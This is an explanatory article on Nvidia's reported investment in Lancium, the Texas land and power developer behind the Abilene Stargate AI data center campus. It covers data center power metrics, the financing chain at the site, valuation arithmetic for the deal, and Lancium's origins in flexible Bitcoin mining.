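# Nvidia's investment in Lancium, the power developer behind the Abilene AI campus

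## What an AI data center needs and who supplies it

The Information, a technology news site, reported on 7 August 2026 that the chip company Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $3 billion in Lancium, a Texas firm that secures land and grid connections for AI data centers. Lancium confirmed on 24 August that Nvidia had invested, but did not say how much.

Lancium owns a 1,000-acre campus in Abilene, Texas, according to Jaiswal (2026) in *Nvidia to invest up to $3 billion in Stargate data center developer*. The campus is the first working site of Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025. Lancium does not make chips or train AI models.

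An AI data center is a building, or several on one campus, full of computers with specialized chips, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) Nvidia designs. The computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which has to be removed. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to the research group's public database of these sites, explains that analysts identify them in satellite images by looking for rows of cooling units beside the building or on its roof, backup generators, and a substation, which lowers the voltage of incoming power to a level the site can use.

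### Power, energy and two ways to count a gigawatt

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is one million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Energy is power added up over time, so a site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour. The industry describes data centers by their power because engineers size wires, transformers and chillers for the highest load they will have to carry. The electricity bill depends mostly on energy. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, a 1.2 GW campus would use roughly 6 to 8 million megawatt-hours a year.

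Gigawatt figures for the same campus often differ because some count only the IT load, which is the power that reaches the computers, while others also include cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI estimates the campus total by multiplying the IT load by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness. It sets this ratio at 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and at 1.4 for most others, unless it has better evidence for a particular site. It had such evidence for Abilene, where it settled on 147 MW of total power per building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) gives an IT load of 103 MW per building. The eight buildings therefore have a combined IT load of 824 MW and a total power of about 1.2 GW.

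Some companies state a data center's size as its IT load, others as the total power the campus needs. In neighboring Shackelford County, the developer Vantage reports 1.4 GW of IT load for its own Stargate campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts this to about 2 GW in total, because Texas summers are hot and the cooling system uses more electricity to save water. Power developers tend to quote the campus total, since the grid connection has to carry all of it. Nvidia sells only equipment that is part of the IT load. In August, Nvidia (2026) announced a deal for a site in Ohio and gave its size as 4.25 "IT-GW", though its blog post about the same deal used plain gigawatts. By Epoch AI's ratios, that site would need a power supply of between 5 and 6 GW.

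The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Abilene's computers alone can draw slightly more. The largest site changes from month to month. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put SpaceX's data center in Memphis at 946 MW of IT power in August. By early November, an Amazon site that serves the AI company Anthropic had passed it with 1,037 MW, and Epoch AI's database now lists the Memphis site as the largest again, at 1,246 MW. Epoch AI estimates that about four in five of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top few sites is uncertain. The trend is clearer, with the record for a single site doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

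### From the land to the chip

At Abilene, the work of building the data center and running AI models in it is divided among six kinds of organization, each with its own costs and source of income.

Lancium comes first, as landowner and power developer. insideHPC's *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center* (2024) lists its services, which run from buying land and arranging the grid connection to site engineering and "power orchestration", a term that covers software controlling when a campus draws electricity from the grid and when it uses its own batteries or generators. Lancium spends early on land, studies and heavy electrical equipment, and earns its income later, chiefly as rent from tenants who want a site that already has a grid connection. Pulse 2.0's *Lancium* describes a $600 million debt package whose first project was Abilene, with substations built for the site. ABI Research's *NVIDIA’s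 US$3 Billion Lancium Investment to Remove Grid Bottlenecks* adds a smaller line of business, licensing Lancium's software to other data center operators. The risk for Lancium is that a parcel that never gets its grid connection is worth little more than ranch land.

A utility, AEP Texas, delivers electricity to the campus over a grid that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates. AEP Texas builds and maintains the wires and earns delivery charges, which state regulators set. ERCOT balances supply and demand from minute to minute, studies whether the system can take on a large new user, and covers its costs with a fee on the electricity that crosses the grid. It owns no wires or power plants. Generating companies produce the electricity and sell it at market prices. A campus can also generate some of its own, and the market tracker Cleanview classes Abilene as a hybrid,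 with a grid connection and a large gas plant on site.

The data center also needs a builder. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, put up the eight buildings on Lancium's land and leases them to Oracle, according to *OpenAI*, from the data center directory Baxtel. Builders like Crusoe rarely finance construction with their own money. Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure for about the first 200 MW. By the following May, Crusoe (2025) described a $15 billion venture for the full 1.2 GW. Sacra, which researches private companies, breaks the financing into $9.6 billion of debt from JPMorgan and $5 billion of equity, backed by a 15-year lease.

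The lease makes the debt possible, because a bank will lend against 15 years of rent from a tenant it trusts. For comparison, Hut 8, another cryptocurrency miner turned data center developer, signed a lease elsewhere in Texas in May 2026. That lease is worth at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, or about $650 million a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). If the tenant takes up every extension, the total rises to $25.1 billion over 30 years.

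Oracle is the cloud tenant. It rents the buildings from Crusoe, fills them with its own computers, and sells the use of those computers to OpenAI. This is the most expensive position in the chain. Epoch AI's cost model estimates that a gigawatt of IT load costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. For Abilene, that would mean roughly $21 billion for computers and $10 billion for construction. This split is only a rough guide because Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site. Crusoe's venture is $15 billion, 50% more than the model's construction estimate, but the computers still clearly cost more than everything around them.

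OpenAI pays Oracle for computing at Abilene and owns neither the real estate nor the chips there. It earns its money from subscribers and from businesses that build on its models. Every company further up the supply chain depends indirectly on that income. If OpenAI fell behind on its payments, Oracle would still owe Crusoe rent, and the joint venture would still owe its lenders.

Nvidia supplies the chips and earns revenue when a company like Oracle equips a building. Crusoe has disclosed 50,000 GPUs for each building at Abilene, so the eight buildings together hold about 400,000. Lancium and Crusoe collect rent over many years, while Nvidia is paid once for each generation of chips and sells into the same building again only when the owner replaces them.

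Other sites divide the work differently. Epoch AI expects SoftBank to own the hardware at two of the seven Stargate sites, and at one of those two a SoftBank subsidiary, SB Energy, also builds and operates the campus. Each site still needs the same jobs done, in much the same order.

### Why a chip supplier cares about land

Dina (2026) wrote in *Nvidia buys into a third land and power company this month* that Nvidia can sell only as many chips as there are data centers to house them. Few customers would store unused chips for long or in large numbers, because the chips would lose value every month and earn nothing. Not every data center can house Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, which work only with liquid cooling. Dina reports that the power of a single rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, will rise from 250 to 600 kilowatts in 2027. Older data centers cannot power or cool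 such a rack.

Nvidia calls everything an AI data center needs except the computers "land, power and shell" (LPS), meaning the site, the electricity supply and the building. Powered land is the first two, a site with a grid connection or other electricity supply secured or in progress. At Abilene, Lancium provided the powered land and Crusoe provided the shell.

For most of its history, Nvidia left all this to its customers. *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an August 2026 Nvidia blog post, says most of them will continue to arrange it themselves. The large cloud companies have the balance sheets and experience to do so. Nvidia makes an exception for the leading AI labs, whose need for computing has grown faster than their credit. A landlord who must borrow for 20 years wants a tenant with a long record of paying its bills, which a young company lacks even if its revenue is growing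 fast. Nvidia addressed this in Ohio by backing part of OpenAI's lease and power payments, whereas with Lancium it bought a stake in the developer.

Nvidia's interest in data center sites comes from the sales they make possible. It expects the 4.25 GW in Ohio to hold about 1.5 million GPUs and to bring in $150–200 billion with each generation of its systems, or $35–47 billion per gigawatt of IT load. Epoch AI puts construction at $12 billion per gigawatt, so each dollar spent on land, power and shell would lead to three or four dollars of Nvidia sales, with more when the owner upgrades. Nvidia published its figures to justify a financial commitment, and they are high. Epoch AI's model includes only $26 billion per gigawatt for all servers and networking. Even at that lower figure, Nvidia's potential sales at a finished site far exceed the cost of the land.

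A data center's grid connection can power a rival's chips as easily as Nvidia's. Google and Amazon fill data centers with chips of their own design, and Baxtel reports that in November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 MW of capacity on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs. A supplier that helps pay for a site can ask for something in return, and in Ohio Nvidia obtained the exclusive right to supply the AI computers. Nvidia compares the practice to reserving memory and chip packaging from its own suppliers ahead of demand. The comparison holds only if powered sites are scarce, and the extent to which electricity is the main limit on AI construction is disputed.

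### Running, leased and pipeline capacity

Announcements about data centers mix capacity that exists with capacity that somebody hopes to build. Three terms keep them apart.

Running capacity is the power that computers can draw today. Even this is hard for outsiders to establish, because a building can have its roof and chillers months before the computers inside are running. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four of Abilene's eight buildings were operating. Days later, Oracle put the operating capacity at 200 MW, which meant only two buildings were operating, and Epoch AI moved its date for the other two to late May. In September, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. Epoch AI counts the last two as running from 1 November, but it inferred that date from the pace of construction, without confirmation from Oracle.

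Leased capacity is power that a tenant has signed a lease for, whether or not anything has been built yet. It is firmer than planned capacity because the lease binds the tenant and a lender can rely on that obligation. It does not indicate when the computers will start running.

A development pipeline is capacity that a developer is working to secure or build, and its certainty varies greatly. One project may have a signed grid agreement and crews on site, while another has only an option on farmland. Baxtel sorts sites that have yet to break ground into planned, prospective and "land bank", with a separate label for those in doubt. Epoch AI leaves out any site where construction has not begun. Developers choose their own categories. insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) carried a March announcement in which Crusoe counted more than 1.6 GW "under operations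 and construction" and a pipeline of over 10 GW. Abilene made up 1.2 GW of the first figure, although none of its buildings was running at the time.

Lancium's own figures are also easy to misread. Its announcement of the Nvidia investment, which appears in BIC Magazine's *NVIDIA and Lancium team up to power 15 GW of AI factories*, gives 4 GW of leased capacity and a development pipeline of more than 15 GW of powered land. The headline describes that pipeline as AI factories, Nvidia's term for AI data centers. *Kirkland Advises Lancium on Partnership with NVIDIA* (2026), a notice from Lancium's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, refers to a "15+ GW portfolio", and neither text makes clear whether the 4 GW is part of the 15 GW or additional to it. For comparison, the 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling, and Epoch AI estimates that they account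 for nearly half of the world's AI computing.

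## Nvidia's investment in Lancium: what was reported and what was confirmed

Nearly every figure for the deal comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information. Neither company has confirmed the price or the size of the stake.

### From sale talks to announcement

The asset manager Blackstone had invested more than $500 million in Lancium by late 2024, according to The Star's *Blackstone invests US$500mil in Lancium AI buildout* (2024). Several technology companies also took an interest in the first half of 2026. The Information's *Power Developer Behind OpenAI’s Stargate Data Center Is In Talks*, which appeared by 11 July, described negotiations over a minority stake and listed Nvidia among the interested companies. The AI company Anthropic had also spent time with Lancium's team but never began formal talks.

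Dina relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had also explored investing in Lancium or buying it outright "last quarter", which would mean the spring of 2026. Lancium would appeal to OpenAI because OpenAI rents its computing at Abilene through Oracle and has no claim of its own on Lancium's next sites. "Explored" can mean anything from a few meetings to a draft contract, and it is not public how far OpenAI got or why it stopped.

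On Friday 7 August, The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to invest $2 billion in Lancium for a stake of roughly 20%, citing three people familiar with the transaction. Nvidia would invest another $1 billion, and its stake could grow to around 30%, once more of Lancium's campuses met certain thresholds, including grid connections. The deal gave Lancium an enterprise value of around $10 billion. Jaiswal summarized these terms for Reuters the same day, along with Lancium's interest in a possible initial public offering in 2027. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

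The $10 billion valuation in The Information's full article, *Nvidia to Invest Up to $3 Billion in Blackstone-Backed Power Firm*, was at the top of the $7–10 billion range the publication had given for the earlier talks. According to the article, Nvidia was buying only shares and would not guarantee anyone's construction loans or leases. That limits its possible loss to what it pays for the shares. In Ohio, by contrast, Nvidia has taken on $105 billion of credit support for a single project, according to Osmonbekov (2026), *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*.

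The Information also broke down the 4 GW that Lancium counts as leased:

- 1.2 GW at Abilene for Oracle and OpenAI
- 0.9 GW at Abilene, in a data center that Crusoe is building for Microsoft
- 1 GW in Turkey, Texas, for the developer QTS Data Centers
- 1 GW in Childress, Texas, where Crusoe is building

These add up to 4.1 GW. The article treats the 15 GW pipeline as separate land, where Lancium was still waiting for the right to connect. If that is correct, the portfolio comes to about 19 GW. Lancium's own announcement left the total unclear.

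That announcement came on 24 August, 17 days after the report. In the text BIC Magazine printed, Lancium first described a "strategic collaboration" to install Nvidia's technology on its campuses, then wrote in the next paragraph that Nvidia "has made a strategic investment". The tense suggests at least part of the deal had closed by then. The campuses are to be "strategic deployment sites" for Nvidia's computers, networking and software, and Lancium will use Nvidia's DSX designs to build them.

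"Strategic deployment site" has no standard legal or commercial meaning, so it could describe a binding promise to install Nvidia's chips or only a hope that tenants will choose them. StorageReview's *Lancium Adds NVIDIA as Investor and Partner, Targeting Gigawatt AI Factories* noted that neither company had disclosed the size of the investment, a deployment timeline or dates for any campus. Lancium named no tenants and did not claim that Nvidia would be the only chip supplier.

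| Term | The Information, 7 August | Lancium, 24 August |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $2 billion, then up to $1 billion more | Confirmed, amount not given |
| Nvidia's stake | Roughly 20%, rising to around 30% | Not given |
| Condition for the extra $1 billion | Thresholds including grid hookups | Not mentioned |
| Enterprise value | Around $10 billion | Not given |
| Loan or lease guarantees | None | Not mentioned |
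| Capacity | 4 GW contracted, up to 15 GW awaiting connection | 4 GW leased, pipeline of more than 15 GW |
| Use of Nvidia's chips | Sites would serve Nvidia's chip customers | "Strategic deployment sites", no stated exclusivity |
| IPO | Possible in 2027 | Not mentioned |

Nvidia had disclosed much more a week earlier, when it announced its investment in the Ohio developer SB Energy. It gave the amount, $1.5 billion, and publicized its exclusive rights at the Ohio campus and OpenAI's expected role as the customer. Latitude Media's *Nvidia’s growing collection of energy stakes* lists that amount but gives no figure for the Lancium investment. Lancium may have granted Nvidia similar rights in a private contract, but exclusive sites are good news for Nvidia's shareholders, so Nvidia would have had good reason to announce such rights across 15 GW of Texas land.

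### What later disclosures add

Some later coverage presents the reported terms as settled. In September, ABI Research described the investment as $2 billion for 20%, with another $1 billion tied to grid milestones, but cited no new source for those numbers. Kirkland & Ellis, which advised Lancium, confirmed that Nvidia had invested but gave no terms. The companies' announcement makes The Information's account more credible, since its reporters had identified Nvidia as an interested party weeks before the companies said anything, but it is not independent evidence for the 20% or the $10 billion.

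Nvidia's accounts are mainly useful for comparing the size of the Lancium investment with Nvidia's other share purchases. Nvidia (2026) filed its report for the quarter to 26 July two days after Lancium's announcement. The company had spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies over six months. That figure almost certainly excludes Lancium, because the quarter ended before The Information reported that Nvidia had "agreed" to the deal. Osmonbekov reported from the November results that the total for the year had reached $58.1 billion by 25 October. Nvidia therefore spent $15.7 billion in the quarter when the Lancium investment became public. If it paid Lancium $2 billion in that quarter, the stake made up about an eighth of the spending.

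Nvidia's finance department described its investments that quarter as focused on "frontier labs, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies". Lancium would fit the last group, but so would many other firms. A $2 billion stake is also small for Nvidia. It equals about 0.6% of the $320 billion in assets the company held in July, and Nvidia's operations had been generating $2 billion in cash every five days.

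An IPO would probably reveal much more. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish audited accounts, identify its largest shareholders and describe its important contracts. Investors could then see how much Nvidia owns and perhaps what would trigger the extra payment. No public filing by Lancium had been found by early December 2026, but the company may still be planning an IPO, because companies can first submit a draft to the regulator confidentially. Others in the business are considering IPOs too. Crusoe had discussed one with at least four banks by August, according to an Axios report that Latitude Media relayed.

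### Working out Lancium's value

The reported stake and the reported enterprise value do not quite fit together. Suppose that Lancium issued new shares to Nvidia, so that the $2 billion went into the company and not to its existing shareholders. The Information wrote that the capital should help Lancium expand, which makes this likely. If $2 billion bought exactly 20%, then all of Lancium's shares were worth $10 billion just after the investment:

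$2 billion ÷ 0.20 = $10 billion

Before the investment, they were worth $8 billion.

Enterprise value is the value of a company's shares plus its debt minus its cash. The idea is to measure what the business itself is worth: someone who bought all of Lancium would take on its debts but would also get whatever was in its bank account. Lancium does not publish its accounts, so both numbers have to be assumptions. For debt, take only the $600 million package that Lancium raised in 2025. For cash, take only Nvidia's $2 billion, all of it still unspent. The enterprise value is then:

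$10 billion + $0.6 billion − $2 billion = $8.6 billion

This is noticeably less than $10 billion. If the enterprise value were instead exactly $10 billion, the shares would be worth $11.4 billion, and $2 billion would buy about 17.5% of them.

The Information specified that its $10 billion figure "includes the investment and its debt". The explanation may be that its sources added the debt to the value of the shares without subtracting the new cash. If so, the shares were worth $9.4 billion, and Nvidia got 21.3% of the company.

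As a rough check, the last column of the table shows the stake Nvidia would own if it spent the extra $1 billion on new shares at the same price as before.

| Assumption | Value of all shares after the $2 billion | Enterprise value | Nvidia's initial stake | Stake after another $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake is exactly 20%, cash subtracted | $10.0 billion | $8.6 billion | 20.0% | 27.3% |
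| Enterprise value is exactly $10 billion, cash subtracted | $11.4 billion | $10.0 billion | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Enterprise value is exactly $10 billion, cash not subtracted | $9.4 billion | $10.0 billion | 21.3% | 28.8% |

Not subtracting the cash best fits the three reported figures (roughly 20%, around 30% and around $10 billion), but other explanations are possible. If Lancium had $2 billion of debt, a stake of exactly 20% and an enterprise value of exactly $10 billion would agree under the ordinary definition. Or Nvidia may have bought some of its shares from existing owners, in which case less cash reached Lancium and there was less to subtract. Because the reported figures are rounded, they support only a range of $9 billion to $11.5 billion for the value of Lancium's shares.

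### Why value per gigawatt is not a price for power

Dividing Lancium's valuation by its capacity gives a poor basis for comparison with other deals. An enterprise value of $10 billion comes to $2.5 billion per gigawatt on the 4 GW leased, or about $0.67 billion per gigawatt on the 15 GW pipeline. These figures differ so much because each assigns the company's whole value to one group of sites and none to the other. Dividing by all 19 GW gives about $0.53 billion per gigawatt, but this values capacity at a campus with a paying tenant the same as capacity planned for undeveloped land with no grid connection.

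A leased gigawatt is surely worth more than one in the pipeline, but nobody outside the deal knows how much more, and the reported $10 billion valuation is compatible with different splits between the two. If a leased gigawatt is worth $2 billion, the leased sites account for $8 billion of Lancium's value, which leaves $2 billion for the pipeline, or about $0.13 billion per gigawatt. If a leased gigawatt is worth only $1 billion, the pipeline is worth $0.4 billion per gigawatt.

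None of these figures is the cost of obtaining power. Lancium would still have to pay for substations and other equipment at its future sites, and the tenants would still have to buy their electricity. An investor in Lancium is paying for the rent Lancium expects to collect in future years, less what the company must spend to start collecting it, with a discount for sites that may never be connected. That rent is only part of what a data center's occupant pays, and Lancium has not published what it earns from its land at Abilene.

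### How the milestone payment divides the risk

The extra $1 billion is a milestone payment, which an investor promises but pays only when the company achieves an agreed result. Under the reported terms, Nvidia would keep that $1 billion if Lancium's next campuses failed to get grid connections. If Nvidia had paid the full $3 billion in August, all of it would have been at risk. Until it receives the last $1 billion, Lancium would have to cover its costs from the initial $2 billion, rents or loans.

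ABI Research estimates that Lancium can need up to three years to arrange permits and a grid connection, and then up to six months to install substations and other electrical equipment. On 3 August, four days before the report of the deal, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a pause in new grid connections for data centers until projects had gone through further reviews. The Information thought Lancium's 15 GW well placed for approval because the utility American Electric Power, the parent of AEP Texas, had already completed the required studies. But ABI Research warned that a pause could tie up Lancium's scarce funds in grid applications, so that Nvidia's money might end up covering running costs instead of expansion.

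A milestone payment is awkward for the developer because Lancium gets the extra $1 billion only after it has solved the problem that makes its sites risky. If the grid connections are late, it has to keep paying staff and suppliers without that money. The promise may still be useful before then, because a lender is likely to take some comfort from knowing that a rich shareholder will put in more once the connections arrive.

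The size of Nvidia's eventual stake depends on the price of the later shares. Suppose Lancium's shares double in value to $20 billion before it reaches the milestone. Another $1 billion would then raise Nvidia's stake from 20% to only about 24%. A stake of around 30% therefore suggests that the companies fixed the price in advance, at or below its August level. A rise from 20% to exactly 30% would mean that Nvidia buys the later shares at a 30% discount to the August price, though rounding could account for all of this. Even without a discount, a fixed price is attractive for Nvidia, because it would pay the August price after much of the uncertainty about Lancium had been removed. Blackstone and the other existing shareholders would give up some of the gain.

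The reports leave open whether Nvidia has to pay. The Information wrote that Nvidia had "agreed to commit" the extra money, whereas Jaiswal wrote that it "could invest" it. An obligation would protect Lancium against a slump in AI spending, since Nvidia would have to buy the shares even if they had fallen below the agreed price. If Nvidia only has an option, it would decline in that case. It also matters whether a "grid hookup" means a signed agreement with the utility or a line that is carrying electricity, since those can be years apart.

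### What a minority stake can secure

Nvidia does not control Lancium. It holds about 20% of the shares, so the other shareholders can outvote it on ordinary decisions. Lancium still described itself in August as a Blackstone portfolio company. Investors who buy stakes of this size often negotiate a board seat and a veto over a few major decisions, such as a sale of the company. It is unknown whether Nvidia did so.

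Even without special rights, the stake probably gives Nvidia better information about which sites will have power and when. This is useful because Nvidia has to plan chip production well ahead and has customers looking for somewhere to put the chips. The stake also gives Nvidia a better chance of influencing a campus's design before construction begins, and makes it harder for someone else to take over the land. If OpenAI had bought Lancium, it could have reserved the sites for its own use and filled some of them with chips from AMD or another supplier. Nvidia presumably prefers a landlord that serves many of its customers.

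According to Latitude Media, Nvidia also invested in Crusoe, joining its $600 million funding round in December 2024 and its $1.375 billion round in October 2025. Crusoe is the builder for 3.1 GW of the 4.1 GW that The Information attributes to Lancium's existing contracts. Nvidia therefore owns part of both the landowner and the builder for about three-quarters of that capacity.

Neither of them normally chooses the chips, however. Oracle makes that decision at Abilene, and Microsoft, which designs its own AI chips, makes it in the building next door. Lancium's chief executive, Michael McNamara, said in the announcement that "every campus in our portfolio" would have "the industry's most advanced technology", by which he clearly meant Nvidia's. His statement does not bind tenants who have already signed their leases.

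Lancium has more freedom with the 15 GW in its pipeline, where it could write a preference for Nvidia's systems into new leases. But its shareholders may disagree about whether it should. If a company using Google's chips offered a higher rent for a campus than any of Nvidia's customers, Blackstone would want to accept, because it earns money from rent but not from GPU sales. Nvidia would lose far more in chip sales than it would gain from its share of the higher rent. Without a contract covering such cases, a 20% shareholder would probably lose that argument.

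Nvidia's investment could pay off even if the shares perform badly, provided it leads to sales that Nvidia would otherwise have missed. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the quarter to July. If Nvidia received all of the $26 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI allows for servers and networking, about 100 MW of additional sales, roughly one building at Abilene, would produce enough gross profit to cover the initial $2 billion. The amount needed is somewhat higher because other suppliers also get a share of the spending. If Nvidia's customers would have found power elsewhere and bought the same chips, its return will have to come from the shares.

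## Lancium before Nvidia: from Bitcoin mining to AI campuses

Lancium began by mining Bitcoin beside wind farms, and it originally chose Abilene for the same business. Michael McNamara and Raymond Cline founded the company in November 2017. The most reliable account of its early years comes from a lawsuit in which another inventor claimed one of its patents, because judges had to determine who had built what and when. *BearBox LLC v. Lancium LLC* (Stoll, 2025) sets out the findings for a federal appeals court.

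### Computing that follows the wind

Bitcoin miners are computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins. They need only electricity and an internet connection, so they can run almost anywhere. Their owners can also shut them off at any moment and lose only the income from that time. In a CNBC story that NBC DFW carried in July 2024, Ali Fenn, by then Lancium's president, said no other kind of load had suited the founders' plan in 2018.

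That plan depended on how wind power affects electricity prices. On windy nights, West Texas can produce more electricity than its transmission lines can carry to the cities. The local price then falls, and if it drops below zero, a wind farm must either shut down its turbines or pay to deliver its output. According to Lancium's *Complaint for Patent Infringement* (2023), filed against another mining company, the founders expected this to happen more often as renewable energy grew.

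Lancium planned to put Bitcoin miners "behind the meter", wired directly to a wind farm. They would run while electricity was cheap. When the price rose, Lancium would cut its consumption so that the wind farm could sell the power to the grid. In October 2018 the company was running 120 miners in Texas, which would have drawn about 0.2 MW if they were typical machines of the time. It had calculated a break-even electricity price for each type of miner and used modified commercial software to turn them on and off.

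By May 2019 Lancium had its own program, which it later named Smart Response. The program tracked data from the wind farm and ERCOT, along with electricity and Bitcoin prices. It calculated how much power the site should use, then signaled some or all of the miners to stop or restart. The SC21 conference biography *Michael McNamara* credits Lancium's software with enabling the first data center to become a Controllable Load Resource, in 2020. ERCOT uses this term for a consumer whose demand it can raise or lower, much as it directs a power plant.

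### How a flexible load earns money

A 100 MW mining site might earn $80 worth of Bitcoin from each megawatt-hour (MWh) it uses. It should then run when electricity costs less than $80 per MWh and stop when it costs more. The table shows one day with illustrative prices, leaving out delivery charges and the cost of machines and staff.

| Part of the day | Electricity price per MWh | Best choice | Profit |
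|---|---|---|---|
| 6 windy hours at night | −$5 | Run | $51,000 |
| 16 ordinary hours | $40 | Run | $64,000 |
| 2 hours of shortage | $1,000 | Stop | $0 |

The site makes $115,000. An identical site that could not stop would lose $184,000 during the shortage and finish the day $69,000 down.

The site can earn more by selling ERCOT a commitment to switch off when the grid needs it. A grid needs reserves in case a power plant fails, and switching off 50 MW of miners helps as much as starting a 50 MW generator. ERCOT pays for these reserves by the hour, whether or not it uses them. At an illustrative $10 per megawatt per hour, 50 MW of reserve would add $11,000 over the 22 hours when the site is running.

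ERCOT gains nothing from switching off miners that have already stopped. If the site had also sold 50 MW of reserve for the two hours of shortage, it would have had to keep 50 MW of miners running, at a loss of $920 per megawatt-hour, until ERCOT ordered them to stop. Unless the site expected an early order, selling the reserve would have been worthwhile only for a fee of at least $920 per megawatt per hour.

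Shutting down at the right times also lowers what a site pays to use the grid. Large consumers in ERCOT have paid for transmission according to their demand at the system's peak in each of four summer months. Lancium (2025), a set of slides for an energy industry group, gives the 2024 rate as $66.80 per kilowatt a year. At that rate, a 100 MW site that was off at all four peaks would have avoided about $6.7 million a year.

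Stopping a flexible load costs money, however. Lancium (2022), a paper for an ERCOT task force, gives the example of a load that would lose $200 by stopping when a generator could supply the same electricity for $50. In that case, ERCOT should start the generator. As computing becomes more valuable, it makes sense to stop it during fewer hours.

### The BearBox patent case

Austin Storms, the founder and only employee of BearBox, had designed a system for turning miners on and off remotely. He met McNamara at a mining conference in Boston in May 2019 and talked with him over dinner. A few days later he emailed McNamara specifications and a data file from a simulation of the system.

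That October, Lancium applied for a patent on adjusting a data center's consumption under a "power option agreement". Such an agreement sets the minimum power the data center must use in each period, much like the 50 MW that the site in the example had to keep running. The patented system uses these minimums and conditions such as the electricity price to set a target for each period that is never below the minimum.

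Storms sued to be named as an inventor on the patent. After a three-day trial, a federal court in Delaware ruled in March 2023 that he had not proved his claim. He had to show that he had conceived the invention, or had at least told Lancium about it before Lancium conceived it independently. The appeals court upheld the judgment in January 2025. As Stoll noted, Lancium had described varying a data center's consumption with the price of power in a patent application fifteen months before anyone there met Storms. The courts also dismissed his claim that Lancium had wrongfully taken his designs, because federal patent law overrode the state law he relied on.

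The case supports Lancium's account of when it developed the technology, but the judges did not have to decide how much the patent was worth. Other miners had similar tools, so Lancium's software was evidently not the only way to run a flexible mine, even if its patents gave it a claim against competitors. US Bitcoin, which managed about 680 MW of mining sites, had software that could shut down unprofitable machines within seconds. In its 2023 complaint, Lancium accused US Bitcoin, which was about to merge with Hut 8, of infringing seven patents.

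### From miners to tenants

Lancium announced the Abilene campus in 2021 as a site for Bitcoin mining and similar work, starting at 200 MW and growing to more than 1 GW. That November, CoinDesk (2021) reported that the company had over 2,000 MW in development and expected "significant capacity" within a year. Lancium appears to have built little of this for miners. ABI Research lists one former Bitcoin site, at Fort Stockton, with a capacity of 25 MW.

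In May 2022 Lancium still described itself to ERCOT as a host for large-scale Bitcoin mining, but in July 2024 it announced an AI data center at Abilene with Crusoe. Between those dates it looked for other customers. By October 2022 it had donated 45 million core-hours to a scientific consortium, about what 5,000 processor cores provide in a year, according to an announcement carried by insideHPC. When Lancium hired Fenn, McNamara said in HPCwire's *Lancium Appoints New Senior Leaders* that she would help "build and diversify the business".

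Mining became less profitable in April 2024, when a scheduled change in Bitcoin halved the new coins that miners receive. This probably did not cause Lancium's change of business, because Crusoe broke ground at Abilene only two months later, and the two companies must have been negotiating before then. Fenn attributed the change to AI, saying it had led data center companies to care less about being near cities and more about large amounts of cheap, clean power.

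Lancium already had a site that met this need. It had won approval for Abilene by 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone Invests $500 Million in Lancium AI Buildout* (2024). In early 2025, Lancium estimated that the volume of new requests for large grid connections in Texas was roughly 14 times that of approvals. By then, the connection it had sought for Bitcoin miners was valuable to almost anyone building an AI data center.

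Leasing also made Lancium's income more predictable. A mining company's profit depends on the prices of Bitcoin and electricity. An AI tenant signs a long contract and pays Lancium a fixed fee per megawatt, which it owes even if it uses less power than agreed. At Abilene, Crusoe's law firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, negotiated a ground lease, in which the tenant rents the land and puts up its own building. Crusoe (2026) announced that it and Lancium would divide the work at Childress in the same way.

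Lancium's new tenants had much less reason than miners to switch off their computers. Its 2025 slides cite analysts' estimates that Abilene could earn Oracle over $10 billion a year. If the campus uses 6 to 8 million megawatt-hours a year, Oracle would receive at least $1,250 per megawatt-hour, compared with $80 in the mining example. Electricity is rarely expensive enough to justify giving up that much revenue. Lancium therefore planned to add batteries and gas generators, which could reduce a campus's demand on the grid while the computers kept running.

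### Investors and debt

Lancium raised $150 million in November 2021 for its mining campuses. Hanwha Solutions, a South Korean clean energy company, led the round, and the Japanese financial group SBI Holdings, an earlier investor, also took part.

Blackstone invested more than $500 million in Lancium in late 2024, a few months after the Crusoe deal. According to BIC Magazine, the money came from Blackstone Energy Transition Partners and Blackstone Multi-Asset Investing. Forkast puts Blackstone's stake at about 50%, but neither Blackstone nor Lancium has confirmed the figure, and the same article gets the date of the Stargate announcement wrong by a year. If $500 million did buy half of Lancium, its equity was worth about $1 billion at the time. The reported terms of Nvidia's investment, less than two years later, imply a value roughly ten times as high.

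The $600 million debt package came in October 2025. The Spanish bank Santander was the sole underwriter, which normally means a bank has committed to provide the full amount even if no other lender joins. Pulse 2.0 reported that Lancium could spend some of the money on projects other than Abilene. The announcement did not include the interest rate or repayment date.

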